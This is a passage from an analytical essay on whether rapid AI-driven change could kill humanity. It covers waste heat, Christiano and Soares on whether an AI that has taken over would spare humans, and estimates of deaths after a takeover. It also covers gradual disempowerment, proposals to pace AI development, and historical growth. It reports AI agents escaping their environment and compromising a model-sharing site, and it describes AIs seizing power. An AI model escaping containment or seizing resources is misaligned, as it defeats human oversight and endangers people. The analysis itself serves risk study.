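The 30 percent figure is the yearly economic growth that Bayesian Investor expects AI to bring. Energy use could grow much more slowly than the economy, especially if most of the new output were software. But if energy use also grew by 30 percent a year, warming from waste heat would rise from 1°C to 6°C in about seven years. Using solar power would delay the 6°C mark by less than five years at that growth rate. Panels add at most about 30 percent as much heat as nuclear or fossil power for the same energy, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

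These results are good evidence that very fast industrial growth can't continue for long on Earth without overheating the planet. They are much weaker evidence that this will happen, because people would have to build hundreds of times as many power stations as exist now, and they could stop building or put the heaviest industry in space. The model is also very simple. It leaves out the time oceans take to warm up, which would delay the rise in temperature, and any further greenhouse gases, which would speed it up.

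### What it would cost to spare people

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why an AI that cared nothing about humans wouldn't just leave them alone. Soares says it could burn plants and animals for energy, and could use up the Sun's energy, leaving the Earth to freeze. It might also want to stop people from building a rival AI. These reasons apply to an AI that has already taken over, but commenters also debate whether machine industry would ruin the Earth as a by-product.

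The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that if machines developed as fast as they could, the by-products of rapid industry would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people. He found this more important and easier to believe than Soares's scenario with the Sun. But keeping the Earth liveable would probably delay the machines by only about a month. He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources.

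Sparing humans would take so few resources that an AI that cared about them even a tiny bit would do it, while one that slightly disliked them might not. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, such as protecting the environment or treating fictional characters well.

Soares replied that the post was only about a completely indifferent AI, and admitted not having thought much about other cases. Soares found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans. But it might then replace humans with an improved imitation, much as people who wanted to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals didn't suffer.

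Christiano's figures are guesses, and the estimate of a month's delay depends on how fast machines could build an industry. But if the figures are roughly right, they count strongly against extinction in a world where people still own the machines. People give their own survival far more than a trillionth of their concern, and nearly all would accept a month's delay to stay alive.

The delay is a small sacrifice only if everyone accepts it. Christiano thought that going a few days faster would gain an AI society almost nothing overall, but could give one competitor a much larger share. He therefore considered conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because one AI might quickly win. Companies and countries run by people could face the same temptation if each feared that its rivals would use the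 month to get ahead. A rule that bound all of them would then set them back very little and could save everyone, but without one they might not wait, however small the shared sacrifice.

The machines might also do less damage at first than Christiano feared. One reader expected them to keep using existing infrastructure for a while, because replacing it wouldn't be worth the effort. The reader would also be modestly surprised if an AI dimmed the Sun by more than 20 percent within a couple of decades.

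### Killing most people and killing everyone

Christiano was writing about billions of deaths, which would be the worst disaster in history but wouldn't necessarily end the species. If 99 percent of eight billion people died, 80 million would be left, nearly as many as live in Germany now.

In a comment on Soares's post, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimated that if AI systems with bad goals took over, there was a 50 percent chance they would kill more than 99 percent of people and about a 33 percent chance they would kill everyone. Greenblatt later cut the first figure to perhaps 20 percent. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expects a large fraction of people to die after a takeover but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, also argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really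 Kill Off Humans?* that killing every human wouldn't be easy.

Killing everyone should be even harder without an AI takeover. An AI trying to kill everyone could hunt for survivors on remote islands, but pollution would reach them only if it spread that far. To cause extinction, changes not aimed at people would have to ruin something all humans share, such as the air or the climate, or ruin every inhabited place separately. A failure of the world's supply chains could starve most people in cities and still leave farmers and fishing villages alive. Warming of 12°C would make large parts of the Earth unliveable, but probably not all of it.

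Many people think the collapse of nature could be a disaster on that scale. The environmental researchers Kareiva and Carranza describe the threat as a loss of biodiversity so severe that it interrupts food and water supplies, worsens epidemics, upsets the climate and makes soil less fertile. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) reports that humanity has crossed seven "planetary boundaries", limits on things such as land use and fertiliser. Beyond them, the Earth may no longer have the stable conditions in which civilisations thrive, though humans can survive long after their civilisation stops thriving.

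EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* argues that humans would survive ecological collapse. The group works to protect biodiversity, so it has no obvious reason to play down the danger. It estimates that each basic service nature provides needs only about 1 to 20 species in each type of habitat. With between 85 and 500 types of habitat, that comes to roughly 7,500 to 81,500 species, less than 1 percent of all those alive. The estimate is very rough, leaving out some services and counting some species more than once. The author thinks it is too low to maintain these services worldwide, but more than enough for a handful of people.

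EcoResilience Initiative also finds little evidence that one collapse causes others. After volcanic eruptions, and after US forces sprayed the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam, neighbouring ecosystems didn't collapse, and the damaged areas tended to recover within 40 to 80 years. The group found only six well-documented cases of the worst kind of collapse, including one in which sea urchins took over kelp forests after starfish died off. None of the six caused a neighbouring ecosystem to collapse.

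These examples are reassuring about local damage but less so about damage everywhere at once, because a burnt forest recovers partly with seeds and animals from the healthy land around it. The group's example of the Netherlands has a similar weakness. The country has kept only about 15 percent of its original biodiversity and is still one of the wealthiest in Europe, but it can import food and animal feed, which the world as a whole can't do.

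Some resources are much safer than Critch's story suggests. According to EcoResilience Initiative, the oxygen in the air would last for hundreds of thousands of years even if plants and plankton stopped producing it. Burning all the world's known fossil fuel reserves would use at most a few percent of that oxygen. Drinking water and farmland are easier to ruin, although people can desalinate seawater and restore poor soil with fertiliser.

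Most of the group's reassurance depends on species loss and phosphorus use continuing at today's rates. At those rates, it would take about 7,000 years for extinctions to endanger people, and known phosphorus supplies would last about 1,000 years. If AI made industry a hundred times as destructive, those times would shrink to 70 and 10 years. The group expects people to notice and protect the few species that keep them alive, much as they would deal with a farming disaster. Seventy years should be enough for that if governments and farmers can still respond, but ten years is a short time to change how the whole world grows its food.

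## Whether people and institutions can keep pace

Whether ten years is enough time to reorganise the world's farming depends on how quickly people notice the problem, agree on a remedy and carry it out. The rate form of premise 3 is about those delays. Rapid change kills people when something they need, such as food or medicine, runs out before they have found a substitute. A rate threshold is therefore crossed when a condition worsens faster than people can stop it or prepare for it. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that this will happen sooner or later.

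### The argument from speed

The closest published version is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which has four premises of its own:

1. Advances in AI may make AI, other technologies and society change very rapidly.
2. Faster change leaves people with less control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
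4. If people aren't continually involved in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts compares the problem of keeping pace to stopping a car. The car doesn't start to slow until the driver reacts, and better brakes don't shorten the distance it covers before then. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers about 21 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, and more than 200 metres at ten times that speed.

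The second premise is the most convincing. Control here includes ordinary safety work that takes time, such as noticing problems while they are small, preparing for the ones people can foresee, and understanding a situation before responding to it.

Whether the third premise holds depends on which events speed up. A trading program may act in microseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each trade, but people can still spend months writing the rules it has to follow. If new kinds of AI arrive every few months, the rules may be out of date before anyone finishes them. If society as a whole changes that fast, the people writing the rules may no longer know what the rules are for. Slow adoption of new technology makes this last case less likely in the near future.

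The fourth premise needs more support than it gets. AI Impacts itself objects that deliberate steering may not play a large role in whether civilisations survive. Nobody plans the world's food supply, for example, and most people still eat. But farmers, traders and shoppers keep food moving through millions of small decisions, so people are still involved even without central steering. Even if the premise is true, a future that is "bad by human standards" might still have people in it. The Human Fragility Argument could supply the missing link between a bad future and extinction, but it is weakened by people's ability to protect the conditions they need.

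The most important counterargument is that AI will probably speed up both the risks and the work of detecting and responding to them. A health agency could use AI to spot an unusual cluster of illnesses, design a vaccine and explain it in every language. AI could also help people take part in decisions faster, for example by reducing a thousand-page proposal to the three choices a minister has to make.

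Responses can get faster, though, without human choices getting faster. If an AI system detected a new virus and distributed a treatment without asking anyone, people would survive but would not have chosen the response. That would still worry someone concerned about loss of control, but it would not support an argument about extinction. The counterargument is therefore more damaging to the argument about strangeness than to the one AI Impacts sets out.

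Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, writes that if very capable AI agents arrive soon after the first serious "warning shots" (early accidents that alert people to a danger), people have less time to act on what they learned. He was writing about agents that might seize power, but the point also applies to a first harvest failure or blackout that nobody can explain.

A further objection is that human extinction would be extremely unusual, so it takes strong evidence to expect it. Another is that the argument seems to apply to many technologies that nobody fears. The transatlantic telegraph cut the time for a message from more than a week to minutes, which surely left diplomats less time to think, but it would have been a poor reason to predict human extinction.

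### A simple model of falling behind

How much AI has to help people adapt depends on how much it speeds up everything else. The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that each year the conditions people live in move a distance k away from the conditions that their laws, habits and equipment suit. Suppose also that people close a fraction s of the existing gap each year. The gap widens as long as k is larger than the amount people close, and it settles where the two are equal:

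gap = k ÷ s

If conditions change by k = 0.2 a year and people close a fraction s = 0.1 of the gap each year, the gap settles at 2. If AI then made conditions change ten times as fast and helped people adapt three times as fast, k would be 2 and s would be 0.3. The gap would grow toward about 6.7, reaching 3.4 after one year, 4.4 after two and 5.1 after three. If people could tolerate a gap of up to 5, it would pass that limit in the third year, even though they were adapting faster than before.

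| Speed of change | Speed of adaptation | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 2 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 6.7 |
| 5 times | 3 times | 3.3 |

People in this example start with some slack, so AI doesn't have to speed up adaptation as much as it speeds up change. Making adaptation four times faster would be just about enough. The size of the gap also depends on how long the fast change lasts. If change returned to its old pace after two years, the gap would peak at 4.4 and then shrink. But if change kept accelerating and adaptation didn't, the gap would eventually pass any limit.

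Nobody has measured k, s or the tolerable gap for a real society, so these numbers are not a forecast. With s = 0.5 instead of 0.3, the gap would settle at a safe 4. A single number also leaves out differences between sectors, since farming might keep up while banking falls behind.

### Critical rates of change in biology

Biologists use nearly the same equation to work out how fast an environment can change before a species dies out. Reinhard Bürger and Michael Lynch published a well-known version in 1995, in *Evolution and Extinction in a Changing Environment*. In simplified form, the best value of some trait, such as the date a plant flowers, shifts by k each generation as the climate warms. Natural selection moves the population's average a fraction s of the way toward the best value, so the average trails behind by about k ÷ s. The further it trails, the more slowly the population grows:

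growth rate = r − gap² ÷ (2V)

Here r is the growth rate of a perfectly adapted population, and V measures how well the species tolerates being badly adapted. Growth falls to zero when the gap reaches √(2rV), so the fastest change the species can survive is:

critical rate = s × √(2rV)

If r = 0.5 and V = 25, the tolerable gap is 5. If selection closes 2 percent of the gap each generation, the critical rate is 0.1 per generation. Below that rate, the population can keep up with the climate as long as it has enough genetic variation. Above it, the population shrinks until it goes extinct, even though it could have lived in the same climate if the warming had been slower. Rate thresholds are therefore coherent and probably exist for many species.

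The analogy with people fails in several ways. Selection works through births and deaths, whereas people can learn a new skill in a month and teach it to others, so their s is much larger and can grow. People also cause the changes that AI brings and could reduce k, whereas plants can't slow the warming. In the biological model, a gap means fewer surviving offspring by definition, but nobody knows how a gap between laws and technology translates into deaths. Outdated copyright law causes few deaths, while outdated rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses could cause a great many.

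The analogy may overstate people's ability to keep pace. A city needs its power, transport, water and payment systems to keep working together, and one system that falls far behind can stop the others.

### Ozone and share prices

Scientists discovered that CFCs could destroy ozone 14 years before the Montreal Protocol of 1987, but for most of that time they had little direct evidence of damage. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and the treaty followed about two years later. At first it only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but in 1990 governments agreed on a full phase-out.

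The Montreal Protocol came in time because CFCs damaged the ozone layer slowly. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing 3 percent a year. That world lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065, so governments had decades to act. If production had grown 30 percent a year from 1973, it would have been about 39 times as large by 1987, when governments signed the treaty. A chemical industry growing that fast might also have found substitutes sooner, but dozens of governments would still have had to agree on the treaty.

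The flash crash of May 2010 happened too fast for people to meet and discuss a response. US regulators later found that one investment firm had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume and made the first program sell faster. A five-second pause in trading gave buyers time to return.

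That June, regulators brought in a new rule that halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The rule took weeks to write, but computers could apply it in a moment. It is an example of the best reply to the third premise of the argument from speed: people don't have to be as fast as events if they know in advance what to watch for and can safely stop. Both conditions can fail. On 24 August 2015, exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 halts, and traders struggled to work out what some funds were worth. And although a share market can close for five minutes without hurting anyone, a hospital's power supply can't.

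In some emergencies AI would help both defenders and attackers. Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a serious flaw in software that most websites run. Once they publish a fix, attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions, identify the flaw and break into sites whose owners haven't installed the fix.

Defenders would have a head start if people who wanted to fix the flaw found it first, but attackers might find the next one first. Owners could also gain time by taking their sites offline until they installed the fix, though this is harder for essential services.

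The responses to ozone damage and the flash crash took anywhere from seconds to 14 years, depending heavily on how many people had to agree. People fall much further behind a danger when most of the world's governments must act together than when an exchange or a team of programmers can act alone. AI can draft a treaty in minutes, but governments still have to be willing to sign it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

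People could also fall behind because the organisations that ought to respond no longer have much reason to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because these systems depend on people. If AI takes over the work, that dependence ends, and people could suffer even if no AI system seizes power.

Most people can buy what they need because they earn money by working. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of US output for over a century. If AI did nearly all the work, most of that income would by default no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people need. Competition would make it hard for any one company to hold back from adopting AI.

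Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The difference can come down to a few percentage points in how fast their share shrinks. If the economy grows 30 percent a year and people's share of it falls by 20 percent a year, their income still rises 4 percent a year. If their share falls by 30 percent a year instead, their income drops 9 percent a year and halves in just over seven years. Even a rising income might not buy enough food if machines' demand for land and energy pushed food prices up faster.

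States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and some of those people can refuse an order. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and relied on automated police would need them much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil money and tends to answer less to its citizens. The comparison is better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would die out. Qatar's citizens are among the richest people in the world, while a small elite in Equatorial Guinea has kept much of the oil wealth. Neither population is dying out, although both governments still need human police.

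Culture has had a crude safeguard, because an ideology that killed its followers would run out of people to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could remove that safeguard. People slowly learned to distrust spam, but AI systems could produce harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

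Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem rather than solve it. If governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They suggest measuring how many big decisions companies leave to AI, requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profit, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and they think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for solving the problem.

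This is a good account of how the safeguards in premise 4 could weaken, but the step from lost influence to extinction is much less developed. Kulveit and colleagues reason that human flourishing takes substantial resources, but bare survival takes far fewer. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge about English landowners, who lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth, but did not starve. For everyone to die, those who controlled the resources would have to be unwilling or unable to spend even a tiny share on keeping people alive.

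### Resistance and uneven change

Jedlička doubts that events would get that far without resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect, but points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike, partly over AI.

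AI will also spread unevenly. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws, labour markets and political systems, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge and thinks a uniform, worldwide loss of influence is unlikely. That would give people in one region a chance to learn from a disaster in another. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this point by arguing that countries that hold back on AI may end up weaker than those that don't.

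Some people may resist AI, since psychologists have found that people who sense a threat to their freedom often try to win it back. Others may defend it because they grow attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their jobs. Jedlička imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", and uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect are strong enough to redirect its development. If people expect runaway AI, their reactions could then prevent it.

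Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and automated police to stop unrest before it spreads. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Protests and strikes work best while governments and employers still need people's cooperation, as they do in 2026. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US voters showed their unhappiness about AI in the midterm elections. Democrats, whose leaders have called for legislation, take control of Congress in January.

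Jedlička gives good reasons to think the slide wouldn't be smooth, but weaker reasons to think it would be safe. A failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at, and a war over AI could destroy the farms and power stations everyone was trying to protect. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, since earlier societies' success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee that people will do so with AI.

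### Slowing AI on purpose

People can also try to slow the change itself. In the lag model, halving k narrows the gap as much as doubling s. Several AI companies now say they want something like this, partly because lawmaking is slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

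In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now. They turned to the government because a lab that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

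Governments can act quickly on finished models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Controlling how fast companies develop new models is harder. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI proposed in June depended on its measurements, thresholds and assessors, but was much vaguer about these than about overriding other laws. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports the idea of choosing how fast AI develops, but complains that no one knows what it would mean in practice.

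AI companies sometimes slow down voluntarily after a scare. OpenAI paused some development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

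*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race. Amodei seems to accept part of that criticism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls for laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, external evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the most advanced development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would bar a new model from helping to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, and that the government could block training or releases.

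On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." This warning is unusually close to the argument about strangeness because the danger it describes doesn't depend on bad goals.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Sacks has a point about fixed costs, especially for businesses that make many small, specialised models. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and remove the safeguards from.

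Other critics think the plan does far too little. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow to 85. Häggström assumes six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would then total 84 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

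The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. If a new model made research 20 percent faster, going without it for 90 days would set a company back only about 15 days. The wait would matter much more if each new model were a large improvement on the last, which is also when people would most need the time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States isn't that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate such an agreement. Krueger (2026) goes further and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable,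 because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits.

Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, there were no new laws. Even a strict law on training new models would leave companies free to use the ones they already have. If change itself is the danger, how fast companies start using AI in farms, factories and power grids matters as much as how fast they improve it. The proposals cover the spread of AI use in much less detail.

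## How people came through earlier periods of rapid change

People who want to pace AI worry that the world will otherwise change faster than anyone can adapt. Many others doubt this, because earlier generations lived through rapid change and did adapt. Their reply, the historical-norm argument, has four premises:

1. The world has changed rapidly before.
2. People at the time often found the change alarming.
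3. Their societies adapted.
4. Most people ended up better off.

The conclusion is that people will probably manage AI-driven change too.

Premise 2 is meant to discount today's fears. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned of "the monster in control". Deseret News (2025) describes parents who fear that a new technology will destroy their children's livelihoods and morals, then reveals that the scene is set in the 1750s. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls history "a helpful guide" to times that feel unprecedented. But some people who feared new machines were right about their own future, so a false alarm about early computers is only weak evidence that today's alarm is false.

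In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from June 2025, Altman predicts that technology will keep accelerating and argues that people can adapt "to almost anything". "If history is any guide", they will find new things to do and to want, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He thinks living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". His optimism depends on developers first solving the problem of making AI systems act on what people really want.

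Six months later Altman told a television host that "the rate of change" was a worry and that the world had never adopted a technology so fast, according to Fortune (2025). If that is true, people's success in adapting to slower technologies is weaker evidence that they will adapt to this one. Fortune (2026) reports that in the same month he also said people would eventually invent new roles, but warned that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment".

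Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite assumption. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform society over decades, with downsides like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they add that harm comes from using AI, not from developing it, so people get many chances to step in. On a slide, Narayanan sums up the outlook for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (October 2026) introduced him as someone who thinks past revolutions provide a road map for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor need history to show only that people can manage change spread over decades, which is much easier than managing the very fast change in Altman's argument.

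In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that people will have to rebuild nearly every institution. They have rebuilt things many times, sometimes well and sometimes badly. His example of a failure is Buffalo, New York, where he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and the later ones horrible, even though a rich country built the later ones. He is "broadly agnostic" about how the rebuilding will go, and thinks that anyone who is agnostic should worry, because life is fairly good now and could get worse.

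A fair test of the argument has to include changes that ended very badly for the people who lived through them. In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) complains that people who turn to history in uncertain times usually pick stories with a consoling end. He points out that those who compare the present to the nuclear arms race know that nobody fired the missiles.

### Longer lives in a faster world

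Since 1800, world economic growth has sped up greatly and people have begun to live much longer. The first three doubling times below come from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world growth. The last comes from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

| | Time for world output to double | Children who die before age five | Life expectancy at birth |
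|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 74 years (1820–1870) | about 43% | about 30 years |
| 1900 | 33 years (1870–1913) | about 36% | about 32 years |
| 1950 | 14 years (1950–1973) | about 23% | about 46 years |
| Early 2020s | 19 years (2000–2019) | about 4% | about 73 years |

This is very good evidence for premise 4. The quarter-century after 1950 had the fastest worldwide growth ever, and it was also one of the best periods for survival. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, told an Israeli newspaper in 2014 that the past "was worse in every measurable way", according to Calcalist's *Prof. Joel Mokyr*.

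The good record is short, though. The table covers less than a thousandth of the about 300,000 years that humans have existed. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* notes that economies often stagnated before the last two centuries.

### From hunting to farming

People in the Middle East began to grow crops about 12,000 years ago, and people in China, Mexico and several other places later did so independently. Farming changed what people ate, where they lived and eventually who ruled them, but it spread so slowly that hardly anyone can have noticed. If the economy doubled every 900 years, as one estimate suggests, it grew by about 6 percent over an 80-year lifetime.

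Farming probably made the average person's life worse at first. A field feeds more people than the same area of forest, but disease spread in crowded villages, and people who lived mostly on grain lacked other nutrients. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the heights of ancient skeletons with heights estimated from their DNA. After adjusting for genetics, early European farmers were almost 4 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, which suggests hunger or illness in childhood.

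Life didn't improve much afterwards either. In its summary of Roodman's research, Open Philanthropy writes that over most of history more output meant more people, while living standards hardly rose "and may even have declined". In most farming societies, about half of all children died before they grew up. Premise 3 holds for the move to farming, since people adapted and multiplied, but Premise 4 arguably doesn't hold for the first 400 generations.

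### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson has argued that farming and industry were two steps in a series. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, starts from estimates of how many people were alive at various dates. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so the size of the population gives a rough measure of world output. Hanson then looks for a small number of steady growth rates that together reproduce the whole curve. His preferred model has three:

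| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about AD 2020 |

Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. In Hanson's account, a new way of producing things starts as a tiny sector inside the old economy and keeps growing at its own pace until it dominates. If a sector that doubles every 15 years makes up 1 percent of an otherwise almost static economy, it will take about a century to match everything else. The growth rate of the whole economy barely moves for decades and then rises quickly. An early sign of the industrial mode was the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double.

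If another growth mode follows and the jump in speed is similar to earlier ones, the economy would double every one to two weeks. A later version of the paper estimates days instead of weeks. Hanson thinks the economy may be close to its limits and have no faster mode.

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is doubtful. Hanson explains that the world is partway through a slow transition, so growth is still a mixture of the old mode and the new. Even allowing for that, the model implies a doubling time of about 13 years by 2020, while the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19. A simpler version of the model gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, which fits better, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry that Hanson can't easily interpret.

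The older data have a bigger problem. For everything before 10,000 BC, Hanson had just two population estimates, both from genetic research. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) also examined the numbers for later periods and found them "mostly extremely unreliable". The economist Michael Kremer's widely used figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book.

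Small errors in population estimates can make growth appear to have sped up when it slowed. Standard estimates put the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these estimates, the doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to about 1,130 years after it, so growth sped up. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling time rose from about 1,670 years to about 2,040, so growth slowed.

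Garfinkel was mainly criticizing a rival to Hanson's account. The rival account holds that growth accelerates smoothly because more people have more ideas, which in turn support more people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* interprets the same kind of data as showing that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. Garfinkel thinks the evidence fits a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as well. One commenter, who considered the idea of separate revolutions mostly folklore, replied that smooth acceleration is the simpler theory and fits the data since 1500, the only period with decent numbers, much better than three fixed growth rates do.

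Roodman also objected, in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that the growth rate only has to rise as the economy gets larger, not in full proportion to its size. He estimates that an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. Projected forward, this sends world output to infinity, most likely around 2047. Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, but he takes it as a hint that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could surge or collapse.

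Such projections have a poor record. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Open Philanthropy says the prediction was evidently tongue in cheek. The world's population on that date was a little over eight billion.

In a third account, productivity growth goes for long periods without accelerating. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, so an economy whose productivity rises from 100 to 102 this year will still gain about 2 a year when it reaches 200. In this account, the yearly gain increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) confirm the pattern across countries and find that professional forecasts also match it.

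Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right. The historical-norm argument can therefore draw on at most two large jumps in the pace of growth, and only the second has left good records.

### Britain's first industrial century

The second jump, the Industrial Revolution, was slow by modern standards. Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and factories spread from there. Yet the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose only 46 percent between 1780 and 1840. At that pace, it doubles in about 110 years.

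Workers at first got little of the gain from the Industrial Revolution. In Allen's figures, real wages rose 12 percent between 1780 and 1840, or about 0.2 percent a year, because most of the gain went to profits. After 1840, wages grew faster than output. Somebody who started work in 1780 would have been dead or very old by then, so the claim that workers adapted and ended up better off applies mostly to their grandchildren.

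Some workers fared very badly during industrialisation. Britain had roughly 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s. Power looms and an oversupply of weavers cut their pay by more than half in a couple of decades, and by 1850 only about 40,000 remained. Altman's precedent of job change after industrialisation holds for the cotton industry as a whole, which kept growing, but a 45-year-old weaver could not easily become a railway engineer.

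City life was also dangerous. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimate that life expectancy in Britain's large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, and did not clearly exceed its earlier level until the 1870s. People kept moving to these cities for jobs.

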